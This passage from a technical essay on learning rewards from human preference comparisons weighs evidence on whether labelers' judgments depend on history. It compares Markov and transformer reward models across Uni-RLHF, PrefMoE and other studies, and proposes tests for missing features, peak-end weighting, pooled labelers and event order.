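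Yuan, Hao and colleagues fitted Markov networks and a copy of Preference Transformer to the workers' labels and to labels from a scripted teacher. They then trained agents on each reward with IQL, CQL and TD3BC, three algorithms that learn from recorded behavior. The next table gives the transformer's lead over the Markov networks in average score. The third group of tasks, Adroit, uses a simulated hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. Entries are rounded separately.

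| Algorithm | Tasks | Lead, human labels | Lead, scripted labels | Excess lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Locomotion | −4.2 | −3.8 | −0.4 |
| IQL | AntMaze | 0.2 | −1.2 | 1.4 |
| IQL | Adroit | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| CQL | Locomotion | 5.5 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| CQL | AntMaze | 13.1 | 16.3 | −3.2 |
| CQL | Adroit | 2.0 | −0.8 | 2.8 |
| TD3BC | Locomotion | 19.9 | −11.5 | 31.4 |
| TD3BC | AntMaze | 1.7 | −6.8 | 8.4 |
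| TD3BC | Adroit | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The IQL rows come closest to repeating the 2023 experiment, and they show almost no effect. The three excess leads have standard errors of about 2.4, 3.4 and 5.6 points, so none differs clearly from zero. The transformer was ahead on 13 of the 24 tasks with human labels, and also on 13 of 24 with scripted labels. In AntMaze, the lead is 0.2 points, compared with the 29 points that Kim and colleagues found.

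Even the 4.8 points for Adroit come mostly from one task. In hammer-expert, the Markov networks averaged 91 with a standard deviation of 62, while the transformer averaged 127. Yuan, Hao and colleagues ran each task only 3 times, so one failed run would produce a spread that wide.

The TD3BC results on locomotion strongly suggest the opposite. The transformer leads by 20 points with human labels but trails by 11 with scripted labels. This 31-point difference has a standard error of about 6, so chance differences between runs can't explain it. We'd expect this pattern if the workers' choices depended on history and the Markov networks couldn't represent that dependence.

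But the learning algorithm is used only after the reward model has learned from the labels, so if the Markov networks had missed something essential in the workers' judgments, agents trained on their rewards should do badly with IQL too. On the walker task with medium recordings, agents trained on the Markov reward scored 26 with TD3BC and 78 with IQL, while those trained on the transformer's reward scored 84 and 79. The Markov reward was evidently good enough for IQL but not for TD3BC. TD3BC may be more sensitive to the scale or roughness of a reward, which the comparisons barely constrain.

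Yuan, Hao and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable and scores better on average, especially where the task reward is sparse, as in AntMaze. They suggest that it captures key events in a way closer to human judgment. But its largest AntMaze lead, 13 points with CQL on human labels, grows to 16 on their scripted labels, which contain no memory, so human judgment can't explain it.

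The two kinds of network differed in more than memory. The Markov reward came from an ensemble of three networks, while the transformer's came from a single one. Averaging several networks usually reduces errors, which may have helped the Markov reward.

### Opposite results from the same labels

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused the locomotion and AntMaze labels from Uni-RLHF to compare a Markov network with PrefMMT, a transformer that processes states and actions separately before combining them. They used IQL and ran each task 5 times. The table sets their averages beside the Uni-RLHF scores for the same tasks, labels and learning algorithm.

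| Tasks | Markov, Uni-RLHF | Transformer, Uni-RLHF | Markov, PrefMoE | Transformer, PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six locomotion tasks | 81.2 | 71.9 | 60.7 | 77.4 |
| Two AntMaze tasks | 61.1 | 54.9 | 25.6 | 48.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay alone | 87.1 | 22.7 | 27.5 | 78.6 |

The transformer trails the Markov model by 9 points in locomotion and 6 in AntMaze in the 2024 results, but leads it by 17 and 23 in the 2026 results. The workers' judgments can't have changed between the two papers, so at least one of these gaps must come from how the researchers built and trained their networks. The two transformers are different designs, yet their averages are within about 6 points of each other, while the Markov averages differ by 21 points in locomotion and 36 in AntMaze.

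Results on Hopper medium-replay show how unstable the comparison is. Markov networks scored 11.6, 70.2, 87.1 and 27.5 there in the four experiments, all of which used human labels and IQL. The transformer's advantage ranges from very large to negative, depending on which score is the baseline.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues attribute the Markov network's low scores to its lack of memory. They argue that a burst of speed may look good at one step but lead to a fall, and that in a maze the value of a step depends on the path so far. That may be true, but the Uni-RLHF networks had no memory either and scored 61 on the same two mazes. The Markov network also scored a point higher than the transformer on one task, closing a window with a robot arm (75.4 against 74.4). Yuan, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the movement being so uniform that annotators hardly disagree about it.

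They also tested whether memory makes a model more vulnerable to mistakes in the labels by flipping a further 10%, 20% or 30% of the locomotion labels at random. For each extra 10%, the average score fell by about 6.8 points for the transformer and about 2.5 for a Markov ensemble designed to filter out bad labels. At 30% the Markov ensemble was ahead, 59.8 to 57.0. This is consistent with the idea that a model with memory has more ways to fit mistakes, although the filter must account for part of the difference.

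Yuan, Wang and colleagues didn't train on scripted labels, so their results can't be used to calculate an excess lead. Other recent work doesn't provide one either. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, also from 2026, calls the Markov network the standard architecture for this kind of learning, and its experiments use only scripted labels.

### What agent scores can't show

Memory could improve a reward model's predictions of human choices and still lower the agent's score, because several steps separate the two. The reward model is trained on the labels and assigns rewards to recorded behavior, an algorithm trains an agent on those rewards, and the benchmark scores the agent on the official task reward, which may differ from what the labelers wanted. The score could fall if, for example, the labelers cared more about a steady gait than about distance. It could also fall if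 the model predicted total reward well but individual rewards badly, as the LSTM did in the Timer task of Early and colleagues.

An agent can score well without a good reward model. Yuan, Hao and colleagues left out the expert recordings for Atari games because an agent can do well by imitating them, without learning a reward. The same is probably true of the walker's medium-expert recordings, where the original Markov network, the retuned one and the transformer all had similar scores.

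The reported standard deviations also omit a major source of variation, the choice of comparison pairs, because repeated runs use the same comparisons with new random starting weights. Hejna and Sadigh trained a Markov network on four sets of scripted comparisons for a task in which a robot arm slides a plate. It scored 54.6 with 500 comparisons, 57.2 with 1,000, 23.9 with 2,000 and 55.2 with 4,000. They note that some sets may be easier to learn from because they chose the pairs at random. The 30-point swing between sets is as large as any of the average leads that these studies report for memory.

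*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tests two models without memory. One assumes that people choose the segment with the higher total reward, and the other that they choose the one with less regret. The researchers divided their human comparisons into separate parts, trained both models on each part, and used a paired test on the scores. The regret model did significantly better with 5, 10, 20 and 50 parts (p-values from 0.003 to 0.043), but not with 100 (p = 0.076). A similar test could compare a model without memory (k = 0) with one that has memory, and its p-value would reflect the choice of comparisons as well as the random starting weights.

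Predictions on unseen comparisons would be more direct evidence. A limited search found no study that reports held-out log loss by memory size on human comparisons, and none that measures how often a selection method detects memory that isn't there in simulated labels matched to those comparisons, though such studies may exist. Yuan, Wang and colleagues held out 10% of the comparisons and kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on that 10%, but they used these losses only to decide when to stop training and didn't publish them.

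The missing measurement would take little compute. Kim and colleagues report that fitting their transformer to 1,000 comparisons takes less than 10 minutes and that training an agent takes about an hour. Five-fold cross-validation of three networks on 12 tasks would need 180 fits, or at most 30 hours on one graphics processor. By comparison, their table of agent scores required 576 agent trainings.

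The number of labelers limits what such a study could detect. The Uni-RLHF locomotion and AntMaze tasks together have 30,000 comparisons, enough to detect an average gain of about 0.003 nats per comparison if the differences in loss are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2. But if each of 100 workers labeled 300 pairs, and the differences have a correlation of 0.05 within a worker, the comparisons provide only as much information as about 1,900 independent ones. The smallest gain the study could reliably detect would then be about 0.013 nats per comparison.

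## Other causes of apparent history dependence

If a model with memory predicts unseen comparisons better than a Markov reward does, and by more than in almost any data set simulated from a Markov reward, overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The builder can conclude that no sum of Markov step rewards over the model's features accounts for the labels. However, the labelers may not be relying on memory. They may see something that the model's input leaves out, or give some moments more weight than others. Pooling labels from people who disagree can also produce the same pattern as one person with a memory.

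### Features the model lacks

Suppose a walking robot's reward model receives joint positions but not joint speeds, and a labeler who dislikes jerky movement watches the robot on video. A Markov reward can't represent that preference, but a window of k = 1 can, because subtracting the previous position from the current one gives the speed. The window predicts better even though the labeler cares only about what the robot is doing now. Similarly, if the state omits the body's orientation, an LSTM may infer from earlier movements that the robot has flipped over.

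To test whether a missing feature such as speed explains the apparent history dependence, the builder adds the feature and refits both models on the same folds. If the k = 1 model was ahead by 0.008 nats before and the two are level afterwards, the window was only a proxy for speed. If the lead remains, speed doesn't explain it, but another missing feature still could.

Early and colleagues point out that fitting cannot settle whether the hidden information is in the world or in the labeler's head. However, they require that the hidden information not affect later states, though the agent's behavior may change it. A count of past flips meets this condition, but speed does not, since it determines where the robot goes next. A working rule for the test is therefore that a feature that affects what happens next belongs in the state, and adding it is a fair correction. A record that affects only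 the reward is memory, even if the builder computes it by hand and adds it to the input.

By this rule, the key in the Key task counts as memory even if the labeler can see the robot holding it. To test whether labelers are remembering the key, the builder can redraw the videos so that the robot looks the same with or without it. If labelers still prefer treasure that comes after the key, they must be remembering the key. If the preference disappears, they were relying on seeing the key in the video.

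Asking labelers for reasons may also help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the example of a labeler who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one because of its size. A reward model can fit every such label by color alone, but a short reason attached to each choice removes the ambiguity. Similarly, "because it limps" would point to a missing feature, and "because it fetched the key first" would point to the order of events.

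Labelers may also judge how far behavior falls short of the best possible, known as regret. In an example from *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024), every step has a reward of −1 and two clips each have a total reward of −2. One agent takes the best route to the goal and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. Since a Markov reward can represent regret, these judgments should falsely appear to depend on history only if the state omits something that determines the best route.

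### Moments that count more than others

The Bradley-Terry model, as reward modelers use it, adds up the rewards of a clip's steps with equal weight. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call this temporal integration and describe it as a simple, appealing model that people's judgments don't follow.

The best-known demonstration is in Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. Thirty-two students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about a degree but stayed unpleasant. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. So did 24 of 37 students in a second group, who gave no ratings during the trials. In the first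 group, the preference came mostly from the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points on a 14-point scale during the ending. Of these, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. This pattern fits the peak-end rule, by which people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last one.

Most of the students also said the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, which can't be right. So the reasons labelers give may also be unreliable.

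Kahneman and colleagues recount another experiment that is closer to labeling because participants judged someone else's experience, not their own pain. They read a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by another person every five minutes, and judged the whole episode. The peak and the final rating together explained 94% of the variance in their judgments, and adding the duration explained only 3% more. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The extra five minutes raise the sum from 15 to 19 but lower the average of peak and end from 8 to 6.

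Later evidence supports the peak-end rule, with limits. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis, found a large and robust peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of duration, beginning and trend. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, takes the same analysis to suggest that the peak matters more than the end. The evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Scharbert et al. (2025) cite studies of well-being that found no effect of peak or end after controlling for the average. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in three national samples in which the duration-weighted average best predicted how people rated a day, and endings hardly mattered. Watching a three-second clip of a hopping robot is probably more like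 an ordinary day than like a cold-water experiment, so the builder should estimate the weights rather than assume them.

A labeler with a Markov reward and unequal weights will make memory look useful. Write r(t) for the reward of step t, and suppose the labeler adds up the rewards and then counts the last one again with weight b. A window of k = 1 reproduces this exactly by giving each step

r(t) + b × (r(t) − r(t−1))

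Summed over the whole segment, the differences cancel, leaving only b times the last reward and a constant that is the same for both segments. To account for the best moment, the memory instead stores the highest reward so far and adds a bonus whenever a step exceeds it. With four event labels, the highest reward can take at most four values, so a four-state machine is enough.

The rival model that needs no memory gives a segment the score

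sum of rewards + a × best reward + b × last reward + c × worst reward

On the invented data with four event labels, the weighted model without memory has 6 free values and the k = 1 window has 15. A four-state machine also has 15, plus 16 transitions to learn. With 800 training comparisons, fitting the three weights adds about 0.002 nats to the held-out loss, compared with 0.0075 for the window's 12 extra values. If the weighted model predicts as well as the model with memory, unequal weights are enough to explain the gain. In a smoother version, the weight shrinks with distance from the end of the clip. At a factor of 0.97 per step, the first step of a 100-step clip counts about 5% as much as the last.

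Kim and colleagues tested history-dependent rewards with equal weights (the LSTM) and unequal weights (the transformer), but not Markov rewards with unequal weights. That combination is the one to try first, because the learned weights in their plots spike at striking moments, when the four-legged robot turns toward the goal or flips over, and this looks more like a peak effect than memory.

An agent trained on a reward with an end bonus will work hardest on the end of the episode, which may improve how labelers remember the episode more than it benefits them. Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should cater to such memory biases, but leave the question to people with more relevant expertise.

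### Several labelers in one data set

Two labelers compare clips of a jumping robot. Labeler 1 gives a long jump a reward of 4 regardless of the landing, and Labeler 2 gives a steady landing a reward of 4 regardless of distance. Each labels half of the comparisons, and every comparison is between a clip and the same baseline, a short jump with a rough landing. The table gives the chance that each clip is preferred to the baseline.

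| Clip | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Pooled labels | Best single Markov reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long jump, rough landing | 98% | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| Short jump, steady landing | 50% | 98% | 74% | 79% |
| Long jump, steady landing | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

In the pooled labels, a long jump and a steady landing are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. A Markov reward has to add the two values, so it can't fit all three rows. A model with memory fits them perfectly by assigning a steady landing a reward of 1.05 after a short jump and 2.95 after a long one. Its advantage is 0.013 nats per comparison, more than the 0.01 that earlier examples treated as worth detecting, even though neither labeler's view of the landing depends on the jump.

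If the data record who gave each label, the builder can fit a reward for each labeler, or a shared reward with small personal corrections, and check whether memory still helps. In the example it would not, because a Markov reward fits each labeler exactly. If the labelers are not identified, the builder can compare the memory model with a mixture of two Markov rewards, each accounting for a share of the labels. With four event labels, this mixture has 7 free values, as many as a two-state machine with a fixed transition table.

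New comparisons can also distinguish between the explanations. The pooled labelers choose the long jump with a steady landing over the long jump with a rough one 74% of the time, but the fitted memory model predicts 95%. If all six pairings of the four clips were equally common, memory would have no advantage over a Markov reward, so the amount of false memory that pooling produces depends on which pairs the builder shows.

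*PrefMoE* (2026) seems at first to address this problem. Yuan, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer with a mixture of experts, which are separate reward heads, and a router that weights them. They suggest that on one hopper task, one expert attends to a stable gait and another to forward progress, much like the two labelers above. They also varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With 10 annotators, the mixture's agents scored about the same as those of a single transformer, and the mixture's advantage grew with more annotators.

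That is decent evidence that disagreement between people hurts a single model, but it doesn't separate the effect of pooling labelers from the effect of memory. Every expert reads the history, so the experiment has no mixture of Markov rewards. The router's input includes the clip but not the labeler's identity, so each clip gets the same score whoever judges it. The whole mixture is therefore still a single history-dependent reward, and in the jumping example it would face the same conflict between 74% and 95%. Separating the two effects would require comparing several Markov experts, assigned by labeler, with one expert that has memory.

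### The shuffling test

Another way to examine a gain from memory is to shuffle the order of the input values. Wang (2026) did this with the 876 robot-arm corrections described earlier. Six models each assigned values to the robot's behavior at every time step, and a small recurrent network used the last ten seconds of these values to forecast when the person would step in. Wang then gave the network the same values in random order, with the same data splits and settings, in 30 runs per model.

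Shuffling significantly increased the forecasting error for five of the six models. The models' average errors were between 0.9 and 1.2 seconds in the tuning runs with the chosen training weights. The error did not increase significantly for the sixth model, which learned only from step-by-step comparisons of the corrected movement with the robot's original plan. Wang attributes this to the model's training data, which come from after the intervention. That explanation is incomplete, because a model that compared the same two movements as wholes did get worse.

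These results concern forecasts of corrections, not comparisons between clips, and they don't show that people's judgments depend on the past. A person who steps in as soon as the robot's current behavior falls below some fixed standard needs no memory. Shuffling would still ruin the forecast of that person's corrections, because the network would lose the order of the values, which shows the latest value and whether they were falling. Corrections also change what the robot does next, so they fall outside the condition that Early and colleagues set for hidden information.

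A builder can adapt the test to comparisons by shuffling the steps inside every segment, keeping the labels, and refitting both models. Refitting is necessary because a network trained on real movement would fail on scrambled movement regardless of how the labelers judged the segments. Shuffling doesn't change the Markov reward's totals, so any change in the gap between the two models comes from the model with memory. Shuffling the order of ten-step blocks instead preserves most of the short-range information, such as speed.

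| Cause of the gain from memory | After shuffling single steps | After shuffling blocks of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Speed missing from the state | Disappears | Mostly stays |
| Last moment counts extra | Disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Best or worst moment counts extra | Stays | Stays |
| Pooled labelers | Stays | Stays |
| Order of distant events | Shrinks | Shrinks |

The entries assume a memory large enough to track the events in any order. Shuffling the blocks reduces a gain from order but doesn't eliminate it, because it still helps to know that a clip contains both the key and the treasure. The builder can distinguish this gain from a bonus for the last moment by leaving the last block in place and shuffling the others.

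The builder can run a better test by showing labelers pairs of clips that contain the same events in a different order, such as "key, treasure, nothing" and "treasure, key, nothing". Under any Markov reward over event labels, labelers should split evenly between the two, even if they give extra weight to the best, worst or last moment. If the true reward is 1 for treasure after the key, a Bradley-Terry labeler prefers the first clip 73% of the time. About 35 independent answers would detect that preference with 80% power, compared with about 530 for the earlier mixed set of four segments. Such pairs are rare in recorded behavior, so the builder would usually have to stage them in a simulator.

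### The case that labelers use history

Some tasks can't be judged without memory. The clearest example is the double backflip, which Kim and colleagues' hopper learned from a transformer's reward but not from a Markov one. The hopper first explored for 10,000 steps. The researchers then collected 100 comparisons, fitted the reward, and recomputed the rewards of all past behavior. They repeated this twice more at intervals of 10,000 steps. Their website also shows a triple flip.

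The history dependence here seems to come from the task itself. The body passes through the same positions in the second turn as in the first, and a landing after one turn can look just like a landing after two, so a labeler who wants two turns has to count them. Moods and biases aren't needed to explain this, and giving extra weight to striking moments doesn't produce a count. Disagreement between labelers is also an unlikely cause, because anyone who understood the task would count the same way.

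Many real tasks have this structure. Early and colleagues mention gymnastics and aerobatics, where a routine chains several maneuvers and it's hard to define where each one starts and ends, although a judge can recognize them by sight. A personal robot may also have to allow for its owner's mood, which depends on how the day has gone. It would be strange to assume that people evaluate such tasks by judging each instant separately and adding up the results.

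### The case for caution

Most comparison data concern preferences that need little memory. In the benchmark tasks, the hopper's labelers followed rules about unsteady landings and distance traveled, and a few steps of the right features can capture both. Their clips lasted three seconds, so there was little to remember. Kim and colleagues chose the double backflip because it seemed to need memory, so it isn't evidence of how common such tasks are.

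Even the backflip is weaker evidence of history dependence than it looks. The MuJoCo simulator doesn't reset a hinge's angle after a full turn, so the torso angle in the hopper's state may already record the total rotation. A Markov reward for height and backward spin would also favor more turns per jump. The Markov agent may have failed because of poor training, which also explains much of the transformer's lead on the benchmarks. The two reward models probably learned from different comparisons too, since each agent generated its own behavior during training.

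People also judge differently when their instructions change. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that training brought people close to whichever rule the researchers chose, either adding up rewards or judging regret. When asked to apply the trained rule to a new task, people followed neither rule. History dependence found under one set of instructions might therefore disappear under another, and training the labelers may be a way to get Markov labels.

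If a task does depend on a count, such as the number of turns since take-off, the builder can add that count to the inputs of both the reward model and the agent instead of using an LSTM. The counter is still memory by the rule above, but it doesn't have to be learned from labels. If an LSTM then predicts no better than a Markov reward model with the counter, the comparisons reveal no dependence on history beyond the count.
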